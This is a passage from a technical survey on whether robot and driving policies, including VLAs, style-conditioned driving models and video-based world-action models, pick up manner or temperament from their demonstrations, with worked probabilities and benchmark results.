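Wulff and Cangelosi compared predictions with recorded demonstrations and never let a robot act on an altered instruction. If an instruction were changed from "go left" to "go right", a policy that correctly went right would have a large error because the demonstrator had gone left. Their results therefore show that some words influence the predicted motion, but not that the models interpret those words correctly. They also note that language probably matters more in other settings, because LIBERO has short instructions and fixed layouts.

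None of the five alterations included words about manner or motive, such as "carefully" or "before anyone notices", which are the kind a persona would respond to. The directions that had such large effects correspond almost directly to arm movements. A persona could affect the motion only through a much less direct connection, from a description of someone's character to how firmly the robot grips a cup.

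### Whose habits the robot copies

If text contributes little, any character in a robot's movements has to come from the recordings. The prior in Xu and colleagues' formula is then a mixture of the demonstrators' habits, just as the driving model was a mixture of careful and reckless drivers. Some of the demonstrators are programs, since about a third of the samples used to train Xu and colleagues' policy were synthetic. The largest difference of style in the data may be between a motion planner's smooth paths and a person's less regular ones. Text still has some influence on their prior, because its image features come from a vision-language model trained on web data.

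The human recordings cover many situations but reveal little about the operators' character. One of Xu and colleagues' sources, DROID, contains 78,544 recordings from 564 scenes, and another, AgiBot World, has over a million recordings of 217 tasks. Teleoperators carry out set tasks through a controller, usually with little at stake, so their recordings can show whether they are hasty, clumsy or gentle with objects, but seldom whether they would lie about a broken cup or ignore someone who needed help. On the scale from mode to character, the recordings could support differences of skill and style, but rarely anything beyond that.

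Developers also remove some of these differences when they prepare the data. The Qwen team discards recordings with almost no movement and those of unusual length, which would tend to exclude the slowest and most hesitant demonstrations. It then rescales each dataset separately and cuts off the most extreme 1% of values at either end. If operators in one laboratory move twice as fast as those in another, and both datasets record each movement as a displacement, the two sets of numbers look alike after rescaling. The difference in speed is then in the conversion from the network's output back to real movements. Post-training can't select it as a trait because this conversion happens outside the network.

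Recordings of people using their own hands may preserve more of how they ordinarily behave. Such recordings make up 6% of the Qwen team's main pretraining data. One collection, EgoVerse, covers 1,965 tasks in 240 scenes, so its subjects did a wider range of things than most teleoperators do. But the team compresses each hand's posture from 45 numbers to 10, which keeps the main shapes of a grasp and may lose the finer habits that distinguish one person from another.

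A policy also needs enough history to recognise whose habits it is copying. Xu and colleagues' policy receives the current images, the arm's position and just one earlier action. Suppose that half the operators are hasty and half are careful, and that their average speeds differ by a fifth of the normal variation from one step to the next. With $n$ independent observations of speed, the best possible guess about the operator is right with probability

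$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.2\sqrt{n}}{2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. One action gives 54%, barely better than tossing a coin. Five seconds at ten actions per second would give 76% if every action were independent. But an arm that is moving fast now will usually still be moving fast a tenth of a second later, so 50 actions might be worth only five independent ones, and the figure would then be 59%. Telling apart dozens of individual operators would be harder still. Several minutes of history might be enough, but few robot policies receive anything like that.

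The background could identify the operator much faster. If each operator works mostly in one laboratory, a single image of the table and walls may be enough to predict how the arm will move. This is like the instruction shortcut, except that the scene predicts the operator's habits instead of the task. The policy could then predict the arm's movements without inferring those habits from behaviour or representing haste as a trait shared by people in different rooms. It could learn to move quickly at one table and slowly at another as two unrelated facts. Fine-tuning on hasty recordings from a new kitchen might then make the robot hasty in that kitchen without changing its behaviour at either table.

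## Changing the manner of a robot or a car

Developers can label each recording with how fast or how well the operator worked, so that a policy does not have to infer this from a few movements or from the laboratory background. Researchers have also searched trained policies for internal directions that already correspond to speed. Both approaches have changed how robots or cars move, but they give little evidence on whether a manner taught in one kind of situation appears in another.

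### Labels in the robot's prompt

In April 2026, Physical Intelligence presented $\pi_{0.7}$, a successor to $\pi_{0.5}$. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, trained it on good demonstrations together with clumsy ones, failed attempts and recordings of earlier models at work. A policy that simply copies all of this tends to blend good and bad ways of doing a task. To prevent that, they put three labels in the prompt for each recording:

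- Speed is the length of the whole episode in time steps, rounded to the nearest 500.
- Quality is a score from 1 to 5, given by a person.
- Mistake records whether the robot made an error in the current segment, such as missing a grasp, also as judged by a person.

In one example prompt, the task is to peel vegetables, the next step is to pick up the peeler, the speed is 8,000 steps, the quality is 5 and the mistake label is "false". Most of the company's robots take 50 steps a second, so 8,000 steps last 2 minutes and 40 seconds.

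Unlike the driving model, which had to infer recklessness, this model is given labels for how well someone works. Ai and colleagues leave out all three labels in 15% of training examples, so the model also learns to act without them. When they run the robot, they always ask for quality 5 and no mistakes, and set the speed to match the fastest 15% of training episodes for that task.

They can also exaggerate the effect of the labels through classifier-free guidance, which compares the model's predictions with and without them. Let $C$ be the full prompt, $C_0$ the prompt without the labels, $o$ what the robot observes and $a$ its next stretch of movement. At each step in generating the movement, the method follows

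$$\nabla_a \log \pi(a\mid o,C) + \beta\,\big[\nabla_a \log \pi(a\mid o,C) - \nabla_a \log \pi(a\mid o,C_0)\big]$$

with $\beta$ between 1.3 and 2.2. Ideally, this multiplies the probability of each movement by $[\pi(a\mid o,C)/\pi(a\mid o,C_0)]^{\beta}$. Suppose the robot grips a shirt by its corner with probability 0.6 when asked for quality 5 and 0.4 without the labels, and otherwise grips it in the middle. With $\beta = 1.7$, the probability of gripping the corner rises to about 0.86. Guidance can therefore make good technique more frequent than it was in the best-rated demonstrations.

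Ai and colleagues tested the labels by training models without them. The model without labels did worse on every task they compared, including making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry, and its largest loss was in successes per hour. They also ranked their recordings of people folding T-shirts and shorts by speed and quality, then trained eight models from scratch, with and without labels, on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of the recordings and on all of them. Adding worse recordings kept improving the models with labels but could make those without labels worse.

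This is good evidence that $\pi_{0.7}$ learned to distinguish good work from bad, but people had labelled the difference for it. The comparison doesn't show whether a model trained without those labels also learned it. To find out, the researchers could have fine-tuned one of the models trained without labels on a few good episodes and checked whether it recovered quickly, including on garments not in those episodes.

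The labels probably control a trait closer to skill than to haste. Ai and colleagues note that faster episodes often contain fewer mistakes, so a request for speed mostly produces competent work. A hurried person who stacks plates crookedly would correspond to a fast episode with a low quality score, which is less common in such data.

All the tasks use the same labels, which makes it more likely that the network represents quality once and reuses it, but doesn't guarantee it. Quality 5 could come to mean neat folds in laundry and no spills at the espresso machine, as two separate facts. Speed depends on the task even more directly, since 2,000 steps would be quick for making coffee and very slow for picking up a spoon. One could test for a shared trait by leaving every poor recording of one task out of training, then prompting the robot for quality 1 on that task. If it became clumsy there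 too, it would have carried the trait over from other tasks. The main experiments used only prompts for the best work, so they can't show whether this happens.

### Labels for driving style

Cars are a better setting for studying manner, because many people drive through similar situations and their choices affect others. In *StyleDrive*, Hao, Jing and colleagues (2025) labelled nearly 30,000 recorded driving scenes from Singapore and the United States as aggressive, normal or conservative. They first sorted the scenes into eleven types, such as lane changes and crosswalks. They then judged the style of each scene with two methods, a set of rules with separate thresholds for each type and a vision-language model given the video. At a crosswalk, for example, the rules counted a high average speed or strong acceleration as aggressive, and an average speed below about two metres per second as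 conservative. The final label was aggressive if either method gave that label, conservative if both did, and normal otherwise. People checked the borderline cases.

Hao and colleagues then added the label as an extra input to four driving models. Three improved on a combined score whose standards for comfort, progress and safety margins depend on the style. The best, DiffusionDrive, rose from 79.3 to 84.1 out of 100. The fourth, which has no view of the road, fell from 63.7 to 60.0. The labels also cut the average error between DiffusionDrive's planned paths and the human ones by 14%.

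Some of this gain may not involve style, because the labels come partly from the recorded motion. From an "aggressive" label, the model can infer that the person drove fast in that scene. A better test gives the model the same label in every scene, whatever the person did. When Hao and colleagues did this, switching from the aggressive to the conservative label raised DiffusionDrive's score for avoiding collisions from 97.4 to 98.2 and its score for time to collision from 92.0 to 95.0. The label itself had a modest effect on how the model drove.

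The dataset labels scenes without tracking drivers across them, so it can't show whether a driver who changes lanes sharply is also likely to speed through a crosswalk. These acts share a label only because Hao and colleagues gave them one. However, the dataset can be used to test whether a driving style carries over from one type of scene to another. Every car park scene is labelled "normal", so a model that drove aggressively in a car park when asked to would have to have learned this elsewhere. The fixed-label results combine all types of scene, so they can't show whether this happened.

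The labels may not even capture style very well. *Composable Driving Style for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that in 77.5% of the scenes labelled conservative, the car was moving at less than two metres per second. Patient and impatient drivers both stop at red lights, so a low speed may not reflect a conservative style. After controlling for the kind of scene, the turn, the road and any car in front, the paper found that the label explained only 3.7% of the variation in how harshly people accelerated, braked and steered, and none of the variation in how close they came to others.

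A continuous scale can have the same problem. *STAGE* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to give each action $a$ in a situation $x$ an aggressiveness value $V(x,a)$, which a user can later set with a slider. The network learns from pairs of recordings, like the reward model for the agent that chose launch pads, but the higher value goes to the more aggressive driving. A rule, rather than a person, decides which recording in each pair is more aggressive. It adds points for speed and throttle and, when another vehicle is within 20 metres, for closeness and for departing from the lane. Applying the same rule everywhere gives a single scale for all situations, which a trait would need, but a timid driver on a fast road may score as more aggressive than a reckless one in a narrow street.

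### Drivers, profiles and instructions

*Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recorded thirty people as each drove through the same twenty situations in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. The drivers also answered questions about their background, driving history and usual reasons for driving. The paper adapted SimLingo, an existing driving model that contains a small language model, to follow both a driver's long-term habits and short instructions such as "I'm in a rush".

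They taught the instructions through reinforcement learning, with the reward

$$R = w_s R_{\text{safety}} + w_e R_{\text{efficiency}} + w_c R_{\text{comfort}}$$

The safety term requires a minimum time to collision, the efficiency term favours a target speed, and the comfort term limits sharp steering and acceleration. A language model proposed the weights $w$ and the limits for each instruction, and experts revised them. For an instruction to drive aggressively, efficiency had more weight, the target speed was higher and the required safety margins were smaller.

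The table gives average driving measures on a standard set of simulated routes. In the "Fixed weights" version, the limits still depended on the instruction but the weights did not.

| Model | Instruction | Speed (m/s) | Acceleration (m/s²) | Lane changes | Following distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | Conservative | 7.21 | 5.29 | 0.70 | 29.12 |
| SimLingo | Aggressive | 7.66 | 5.39 | 0.75 | 25.99 |
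| Fixed weights | Conservative | 7.75 | 5.37 | 0.75 | 26.90 |
| Fixed weights | Aggressive | 7.86 | 5.29 | 0.78 | 26.46 |
| Drive My Way | Conservative | 6.18 | 5.26 | 0.60 | 30.05 |
| Drive My Way | Aggressive | 7.72 | 6.01 | 0.70 | 26.37 |

In the full model, the aggressive instruction raised acceleration by 14% compared with the conservative one, while in SimLingo, which was not trained with the rewards, the difference was 2%. Most of the difference in acceleration therefore came from the rewards. Following distance shrank by 3.7 metres in the full model and by 3.1 metres in SimLingo, so SimLingo seems to have already associated aggressive instructions with smaller gaps, whether through its language model or its earlier training on driving. The version with fixed weights almost lost this association. Its following distance differed by only 0.4 metres, which suggests that further training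 can also weaken a style that a model already has.

Lane changes increased from 0.60 to 0.70, although the reward does not include them. Overtaking can help a car reach a higher speed, so the increase looks like a change of intent. The aggressive car also completed fewer routes successfully, 67.4% against 71.6%.

To represent drivers' habits, Wang and colleagues trained one network to turn a driver's written profile into a list of numbers and another to do the same with a stretch of that person's driving. Training made the two lists similar when they came from the same driver. The driving model then received the list for a profile, and its training rewarded driving like the person described. The researchers used 25 people for this training and held out another five.

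The model imitated two of the held-back drivers on twelve routes each, using only their written profiles. For both drivers, a classifier put the model's driving in the right group of similar drivers on ten of the twelve routes. An earlier method, which used measured preferences for speed and comfort, matched the right group on three routes for one driver and four for the other. Human evaluators rated the similarity to the person's own driving at about 8 out of 10.

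Of the driving studies, this one comes closest to choosing a character from a description. The text encoder had learned from ordinary writing before it saw any profiles, so it may already have associated certain kinds of people with certain ways of driving. It may also have learned from the 25 training drivers which answers go with speed. Testing it on profiles of people very unlike those 25 would help separate the two explanations.

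The model's manner was also consistent. Wang and colleagues report four drivers in detail, and two of them drove faster than the other two in all four kinds of situation, from emergency braking to merging. In emergency-braking scenes, an instruction to drive aggressively raised one of the faster drivers' speed from 8.06 to 9.58 metres per second and one of the slower drivers' from 4.61 to 4.97, so the difference between them persisted.

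However, the training partly built this consistency in. To show the model how another driver would have behaved on a route, the researchers multiplied the recorded driver's actions by the ratio of the two people's average actions on that route. This treats the difference between two people as one factor that applies throughout the route, whereas a real driver may be bold when merging and timid near pedestrians. The researchers also tested the model only in kinds of situation it had trained on. Because all thirty people drove the same twenty situations, the data could support a much stronger test. For example, the researchers could learn a new driver's habits from merging alone, then compare the model's behaviour near pedestrians with that person's.

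### Style vectors that add up

Zheng and colleagues avoid labels by treating whole driving programs as drivers. They took six existing planners as teachers and, for each one, trained a small set of extra weights that made a shared driving model imitate the teacher's paths. If $h_0(x)$ is the model's internal activity in scene $x$ and $h_p(x)$ is its activity with the extra weights for teacher $p$, the style is the difference between them, which they can scale by a factor $\alpha$:

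$$c(x) = h_0(x) + \alpha\,\big[h_p(x) - h_0(x)\big]$$

The part of the model that produces the path then receives $c(x)$. Adding the extra weights in chosen proportions before computing the difference blends several teachers.

The harshness score combines peak acceleration, peak braking and two kinds of jerk, and 0 matches human drivers. The unmodified model scored 0.47. As $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 1 in equal steps, the vector from the harshest teacher, DiffusionDriveV2, raised the score to 0.53, 1.50, 2.78 and 3.24. The vector from a smoother teacher, GTRS, lowered the score to 0.05. The overall driving score stayed at or above 0.90 out of 1, so the harsher styles did not simply come from the model losing its ability to drive.

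Adding the vectors gives less predictable results. If their effects added up, a blend of 60% DiffusionDriveV2 and 40% GTRS would score about 1.96, but it scored 2.66. With a third teacher, TransFuser, 30% DiffusionDriveV2 scored 0.73 instead of the expected 1.05, and 70% scored 2.89 instead of 2.30. In these blends, the harsh style has little effect until it makes up a large share, and then it dominates.

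The results for closeness to other road users are stronger evidence against a single trait of aggressiveness. Every original teacher left wider gaps than human drivers did, but every style learned from a teacher left narrower ones. Across six blends that Zheng and colleagues list, harshness ranged from 1.04 to 2.94, while the closeness score stayed between 2.12 and 2.35 and did not rise with harshness. If the vectors had captured recklessness, the harsher blends should also have driven closer to others.

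This result may reflect the test as much as the vectors. Most of the test scenes are open road with few other vehicles, and Zheng and colleagues regard their measure of closeness as preliminary. Their model also generates 16 paths and a separate program chooses one, which could affect the gaps. Still, copying one part of a driver's manner clearly did not copy the rest.

The vectors came from the teachers' paths, so the experiment doesn't show that the shared model already contained these styles. The training and test scenes were also of the same general kind. Learning a vector only from motorway driving and testing it in town would show whether the style carries over to a different kind of scene.

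### Directions for speed inside a robot model

Researchers can look for a trait that nobody labelled by searching a model's internal activity, as others did for skill in chess networks and evil in language models. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, did this for speed and height. Each layer of the language part of a VLA contains a feed-forward network, whose output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

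$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\,w_i$$

The vectors $w_i$ stay fixed while the robot works, and the input $x$ determines only how strongly each one is active, $f_i(x)$. Because the vectors occupy the same space as the model's final output, the researchers can compute which tokens each one would make most likely. If many of a vector's top tokens are words such as "slow", it goes into a cluster for slowness. To steer the robot, the researchers set $f_i(x)$ to a fixed number $\alpha$ for every vector in the cluster and leave the others alone.

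They first checked whether robot training had destroyed such vectors. They picked ten random vectors from each layer and looked for a common theme among each one's top 30 tokens. Themes were about as common in the robot model $\pi_0$ as in PaliGemma, the vision-language model it came from. Robot training had left many of these vectors intact, although Karne and Balaji found, using probes, that information about harm had become harder to read. But a vector that promotes related words may play no part in choosing a movement, so the steering experiments matter more.

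In simulation, Häon and colleagues steered OpenVLA on ten long household tasks, with ten runs per task and a range of cluster sizes and strengths. The robot's hand moved 28% further on average with the "fast" cluster active than with the "slow" one. The effects varied considerably, and in at least one setting the difference was slightly reversed. The comparison also can't show which cluster caused the difference. But the researchers chose the vectors only by the words associated with them, without any recordings of fast or slow motion. They also used the same clusters on all ten tasks, which matters because a shared trait has to affect many tasks in the same way.

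For a test on a real arm, they fine-tuned a version of $\pi_0$ on 120 recordings of someone moving a toy seal to a plate at various speeds, and on 75 of someone lifting a toy penguin to various heights on the way to a basket. The instructions never mentioned speed or height. The researchers compared their clusters with randomly chosen vectors and with an added word in the instruction, running each condition ten times.

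The "slow" cluster produced the slowest movements and the "low" cluster the lowest path. Random vectors changed little, and the added words had less effect than the clusters. The "fast" and "high" clusters produced movements similar to those without any intervention. Häon and colleagues suggest that the model may already have represented its ordinary movements as fast and high, much as a chess network gained little from a signal for stronger play when already playing near its limit. It is also easier to slow a policy down than to speed it up, though the small effect of random vectors makes general damage a less likely explanation.

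The speed test was also less direct than the height test. The arm carried out only the unsteered movements, while the computer calculated what each steered version would have done next from the same position. The comparison was fair at each moment, but the test doesn't show how a whole run at the slower pace would have gone.

This is the study of manner that comes closest to selecting an unlabelled trait. The recordings contained slow and fast movements, and a concept from the language part was enough to select the slow ones. The study also bears on why robots ignore norms learned from text, because it suggests that at least one concept in the language part can affect how the arm moves.

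Slowness alone doesn't show that a robot is being cautious. Häon and colleagues warn that a cluster can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and they measured only speed and height. If the cluster represented caution, steering with it should also make the robot grip fragile things more gently and keep further from obstacles. Both would be fairly easy to measure.

In a later test, a 2026 study using sparse autoencoders, the method did no better than random vectors when the targets were colours. This weakens the claim that the method works for concepts in general, but the study did not closely repeat the speed experiment, because a colour determines which object the robot should go to, not how it should move. The study also used only ten rollouts per condition, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. If each rollout counts as a success or a failure, two groups of ten have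 to differ by about five or six successes before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

### A personality above the controller

*PEPA* (2026) instead puts a robot's personality in a written description, which a language model interprets to direct a separate controller. Such a robot can have a character in much the same sense as a chatbot. A cautious personality might lead it to check a room before entering, and a curious one to explore. But the controller needn't represent caution or curiosity, because it only has to carry out the language model's instructions.

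Some newer robot models are partly built this way. In Ai and colleagues' system, a high-level policy can choose the next step in words, such as "open the fridge door", and pass it to the model that moves the arms. This policy learned new tasks from people's spoken coaching, without new recordings of movement. Harmful training could presumably reach the policy in the same way. If a few bad examples changed the policy's character, the robot might choose worse actions in many unrelated situations but still carry them out as smoothly and competently as before.

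## Video models and the robots built on them

World-action models may give robots another source of character. They start from a video generator trained on clips that show people hurrying, hesitating and helping one another. If the generator learned something about temperament from these clips, a robot built on it might inherit that temperament even if nobody wrote a personality for it.

### How a video generator learns

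Cosmos-Predict2, a generator from NVIDIA with two billion weights, turns a starting image and a text description into a short clip. Kim, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Cosmos Policy*, describe its training. A separate network first compresses each training clip into latent frames, which are smaller arrays of numbers. It encodes the first frame alone and merges later frames in groups of four, so 49 frames become 13 latent ones. Training adds random noise to every latent frame except the first, and the generator learns to recover the clean clip by lowering

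$$\text{loss}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big\lVert D_\theta(x_0+n;\,\sigma, c) - x_0\big\rVert^2\Big]$$

Here $x_0$ is the clean clip, $n$ is noise of strength $\sigma$, $c$ is the text and $D_\theta$ is the generator's estimate of the clean clip. To produce a new clip, the generator starts from noise and removes it in steps.

Text enters through $c$. T5-XXL, a network trained on written text, converts the caption into numbers, which the generator uses each time it removes noise.

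For a given noisy clip, first frame and caption, the lowest loss comes from the average of all the clean clips that fit them. Whether the generator has to model people to find this average depends on how heavy the noise is. Suppose that someone is equally likely to put a cup down quickly or slowly, and that the two versions of the clip differ by 0.5 in each of 1,000 latent numbers. From the noisy clip alone, the best possible guess about the version is right with probability

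$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.5\sqrt{1000}}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. This is practically 100% at $\sigma = 1$, 79% at $\sigma = 10$ and 56% at $\sigma = 50$. Light noise leaves the person's speed visible. Only under heavy noise does the generator gain much by inferring it from the first frame, for instance from a tense posture. When the generator produces a new clip, the heavy-noise steps come first, so they largely settle how the person will move.

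Captions can weaken even this incentive. In *Video Prediction Policy 2*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) further trained the video generator Wan2.1 on clips, 1 to 12 seconds long, of people and robots handling objects. To leave little uncertainty about what happens next, they had a vision-language model write captions that specify the object, the hand or gripper, and the sequence and manner of the movement. If a caption already says that a hand moves slowly, the generator can predict the movement without inferring a cautious person. A 12-second clip also seldom shows the same person in two different situations, so it can't teach the generator that people who slam drawers also skip safety checks.

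### From mental states to behaviour

*MindWorldBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether generators can turn a mental state into fitting behaviour. Each test supplies an image and a text describing what the person in the image perceives, believes or wants, without naming an action. In one example, a man believes that an object is in a box that is really empty, and a fitting video shows him opening that box. The benchmark has 744 prompts, two for each of 372 images. The two prompts describe different mental states, so they call for different actions.

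*SVBench* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes only visible cues in its prompts and omits the characters' mental states. In one prompt, a woman keeps reaching for a pen under a table but can't get to it, while a boy watches from nearby. A good video shows the boy helping. Peng and colleagues started from thirty classic psychology experiments, kept the fifteen that fit into a clip of 5 to 10 seconds, and wrote nine prompts for each, for a total of 135.

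The table shows results for generator families that appear in both benchmarks, with the version in brackets, and for Sora 2 Pro, which scored highest in *SVBench*. The two columns measure different things on different scales.

| Generator | *MindWorldBench*, fitting action | *SVBench*, overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Sora | – | 79.6% (2 Pro) |
| Veo | 59.5% (3.1) | 72.4% (3.1) |
| Kling | 47.2% (V3) | 52.2% (2.5 Turbo) |
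| Wan | 28.7% (2.2) | 48.3% (2.2) |
| HunyuanVideo | 23.0% (1.5) | 30.8% (original) |
| LongCat-Video | 22.2% | 39.2% |
| Hailuo | 13.0% (2.3) | 56.4% (02) |
| LTX | 11.9% (2.3) | 27.6% (1.0) |

Veo scored 59.5%, the best of the eleven results in *MindWorldBench*. Even this is modest, because a generator that ignored the text but always showed one of the two relevant actions would be right half the time. The others scored below 50%, partly because they often showed neither action. Li, Liu and colleagues also describe an "omniscient bias", in which people in the videos act on the facts in the image rather than on what they believe. For example, a man who should open the empty box may go straight to the object. The persona selection model began with a language model's ability to track what each character in a story believes. Most of these generators do this poorly or can't show it in their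 videos.

Success on both prompts for the same image would be a more direct sign that a generator uses the mental state. Li, Liu and colleagues report such figures, but those for Kling (50.0%) and Wan 2.6 (51.1%) are higher than the same models' overall accuracy. This is impossible if both measures cover all the prompts, so the overall accuracy is safer to rely on.

The *SVBench* scores make the models look better because each one averages five yes-or-no judgements, including whether the video looks plausible. In one clip, a man should have followed a woman's gaze to a drawer, but the two just talked to each other. The clip still earned one point out of five. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the videos. Ten human annotators rated 160 of them and were stricter than Gemini about whether the intended social event took place.

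Neither benchmark has a human baseline. In *MindWorldBench*, ten experts rated 100 videos, but only as a check on another automatic judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which matched the experts' majority judgment on the action in 92% of cases. The 86.9% human pass rate in *SVBench* is the share of prompts that people considered well written.

In both benchmarks, the text prompt may account for much of the models' performance. *MindWorldBench* explicitly states the belief or desire, and a text encoder may already link a belief that something is in a box with opening the box. *SVBench* leaves out the outcome but still describes the cues. Guo and colleagues also point out that prompt enhancement, in which a system expands a short prompt into a detailed one, is an important part of modern video generators. If a commercial system uses a language model for this, the language model could determine the action,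 and the generator would only depict it.

Peng and colleagues made easy, medium and hard versions of their prompts by removing cues. From the easy to the hard version, Kling's score fell from 58.0% to 44.6% and Hailuo's from 62.6% to 49.8%, while Sora's rose from 73.8% to 79.4%. The weaker systems seem to rely on cues in the prompt. Sora may infer more on its own, though the result can't show whether the inference happens in the video generator or in a step that processes the text.

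Models trained on video without captions, such as Meta's V-JEPA line, allow a cleaner test, because anything they represent about people's aims must come from the video itself. *Native Action-Prior Learning from Videos for World Action Models* notes that robots already use V-JEPA 2's representations for planning. An experimenter could show such a model a person sitting between two cups and train a probe on its representations to predict which cup the person will take. The probe would have to be more accurate than one given only the person's posture and gaze, since these can be enough to predict the choice without any representation of an aim.

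Success on that test would still concern only one aim at one moment. The two benchmarks likewise test for intent at most, and neither checks whether someone who is careless in one scene stays careless in another. *SVBench* even penalises some variety of character. If one boy in five would leave the woman to reach for her own pen, a generator that matched that proportion would fail the prompt a fifth of the time.

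### Many characters and no fixed role

A video generator does not meet the fourth condition for selection, which is a fixed role such as the Assistant's turn in a dialogue. It depicts the woman, the boy and anyone who walks past, without taking the role of any one of them. Even if it modeled temperament very well, post-training would have no single character to refine.

If a developer fine-tunes a video generator on fifty clips of people clearing tables carelessly, the generator could learn that tables get cleared carelessly, that captions in this developer's style go with careless people, or that people in general are careless. Only the last would change how its characters behave on a staircase. As with the extra reckless driver, fifty more careless people are weak evidence about people in general, but the carelessness could still spread to other scenes because the same weights generate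 them.

The person behind the camera comes closest to a fixed role, since someone filmed or edited most clips. Guo and colleagues say that developers optimise generators mainly for creative content and visual appeal. This may favour footage from a certain kind of film-maker, but it would presumably change lighting and framing more than how people on screen treat one another.

First-person video is a better candidate, because the hands at the bottom of the picture always belong to whoever wears the camera. More than 80% of Guo and colleagues' data is two-handed recordings from people and robots with a similar viewpoint. A generator trained on these recordings learns that one position in the picture belongs to the actor, and a robot policy built on the generator takes over that position. The generator therefore has a role for the actor, although many people and machines filled that role during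 training.

### Turning a generator into a robot policy

In *Cosmos Policy*, Kim and colleagues turned Cosmos-Predict2 into a robot policy without adding any parts to the network. They put everything the robot needs into the sequence of latent frames that the generator was already trained to denoise. For a robot with three cameras, this works as follows.

1. The current camera images become latent frames, as they would in an ordinary video.
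2. The robot's joint positions, its next stretch of actions and a value each get a latent frame of their own. Kim and colleagues rescale these numbers to lie between −1 and 1 and copy them until they fill the frame.
3. The eleven latent frames go into a fixed order: a blank, the current joint positions, three current images, the actions, the future joint positions, three future images and the value.
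4. The network receives the current frames without noise and removes the noise from all the others.

The value estimates how well the task will turn out from the predicted future state. If $s$ is the current state, $a$ the actions, $s'$ the future state and $V$ the value, the same network can learn three predictions, depending on which frames are free of noise:

$$\underbrace{p(a, s', V \mid s)}_{\text{policy}}, \qquad \underbrace{p(s', V \mid s, a)}_{\text{world model}}, \qquad \underbrace{p(V \mid s, a, s')}_{\text{value function}}$$

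Half of each training batch teaches the policy, and a quarter goes to each of the others.

The policy needed little robot data. With 50 demonstrations per simulated task, it succeeded in 98.5% of attempts on LIBERO and 67.1% on RoboCasa, a set of 24 kitchen tasks. Most of the models it narrowly beat on RoboCasa had used 300 or more demonstrations per task. Kim and colleagues also collected 185 demonstrations for four tasks on a real two-armed robot, including only 15 for folding shirts. The policy completed 93.6% of the work on average, more than $\pi_{0.5}$ did after fine-tuning on the same demonstrations.

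To find out how much the network's performance depended on video training, the researchers also trained it from random weights. It scored only 3.9 percentage points lower on LIBERO, so high scores on familiar tasks are weak evidence of what a robot's network learned from video. On shirt folding, the score fell from 99.5 to 80.8, and the arms moved so jerkily that the researchers stopped testing to avoid damaging the robot. This may be a small example of video training affecting a robot's manner of moving, but it may also be that 15 demonstrations were too few for a network starting from random weights.

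The robot can use the predicted values to plan by proposing several sequences of actions, predicting the result of each and carrying out the one with the highest value. After the model was trained further on 648 recorded attempts, planning raised the average score on two difficult tasks by 12.5 points, though each decision took about five seconds. Planning this way selects for success, not for the manner in which the robot moves. The robot would reject a careless movement only if the model predicted that it would spoil the task, and before the further training the model sometimes failed to predict that the robot would lose its grip.

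### Could a temperament reach the arm?

Cosmos Policy has one advantage over most VLAs for carrying temperament into a robot's actions. The same network that learned to predict how people move also produces the robot's actions, whereas many VLAs train a new action expert from random weights. If the network represents haste in a way that applies to all moving bodies, robot training could use that representation directly.

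However, the policy receives only the current observation, so it has no record of how it has been behaving. It also starts from fresh noise for each stretch of action, which lasts two seconds on the real robot. Suppose 10% of the people it learned from were hasty and nothing in the current image shows whose style to follow. Each stretch would then be hasty with probability 0.1, regardless of the earlier stretches. In a task of ten stretches, the chance of at least one hasty stretch is $1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$, but the chance that all ten are hasty is one in ten billion. The robot would have occasional hasty moments but no lasting temperament. Fine-tuning could make every stretch more likely to be hasty, or the robot might continue in a hasty style because the current image shows the crooked plates it has just stacked.

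A generator may also fail to apply what it has learned about hands to grippers. Guo and colleagues gave several generators 50 images of human hands and 50 of robots, each with an instruction. An automatic judge found that the original Wan2.1 followed the instruction in 32% of the videos with hands and only 4% of those with robots. After Guo and colleagues trained it on handling objects, it did so in 80% of the videos with hands and 90% of those with robots. Until it was also trained on robots, the generator could evidently apply little of what it had learned from general video to them. A habit such as putting glasses down gently would presumably have the same difficulty carrying over from hands to grippers.

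*Native Action-Prior Learning from Videos for World Action Models* describes a more direct way to learn actions from video. Its model, NAVA-WAM, has a video part and an action part that exchange information. In the first stage of training, the video part stays frozen and the action part receives only noise in place of actions. Both parts can use the current latent frame and a noisy version of the next one. Because only the action part can change, reducing the error in the predicted next frame trains it to represent what happened between the two frames. Robot demonstrations then teach it which commands produce such changes. On a real arm, NAVA-WAM succeeded in 93.3% of attempts at tabletop tasks, compared with 66.7% for DreamZero and 53.3% for $\pi_{0.5}$.

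The action part might learn to distinguish fast movements from slow ones this way, since they change the picture by different amounts. But the first stage treats each pair of neighbouring latent frames separately, so the action part can't learn that the person who just reached quickly also tends to put things down hard. It may learn many ways of moving from video without learning which ones belong to the same person.

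### What action training costs

A robot that has practised putting cream cheese in a bowl and putting the bowl on a cabinet may still fail when asked to put the cream cheese on the cabinet. Mishra, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested policies on recombined LIBERO tasks of this kind in *Understanding and Mitigating the Video-Action Generalization Gap via Temporal Ratio*.

| Policy | Practised tasks | Recombined tasks |
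|---|---|---|
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 10.5% |
| Fast-WAM | 97.6% | 9.4% |
| DiT4DiT | 98.6% | 6.4% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 96.9% | 26.8% |
| Mishra and colleagues' best | 94.0% | 59.4% |

The first three are built on video generators, which can often depict new combinations of familiar things. Mishra and colleagues conclude that policies often lose this ability when they train on actions. As with text knowledge in VLAs, the ability may be gone or just unused. In one example from their paper, the generator predicted the right future for a recombined task, but the network that produces the actions did not follow the prediction and repeated a practised movement. In another, the robot completed a practised task correctly even though the prediction was wrong.

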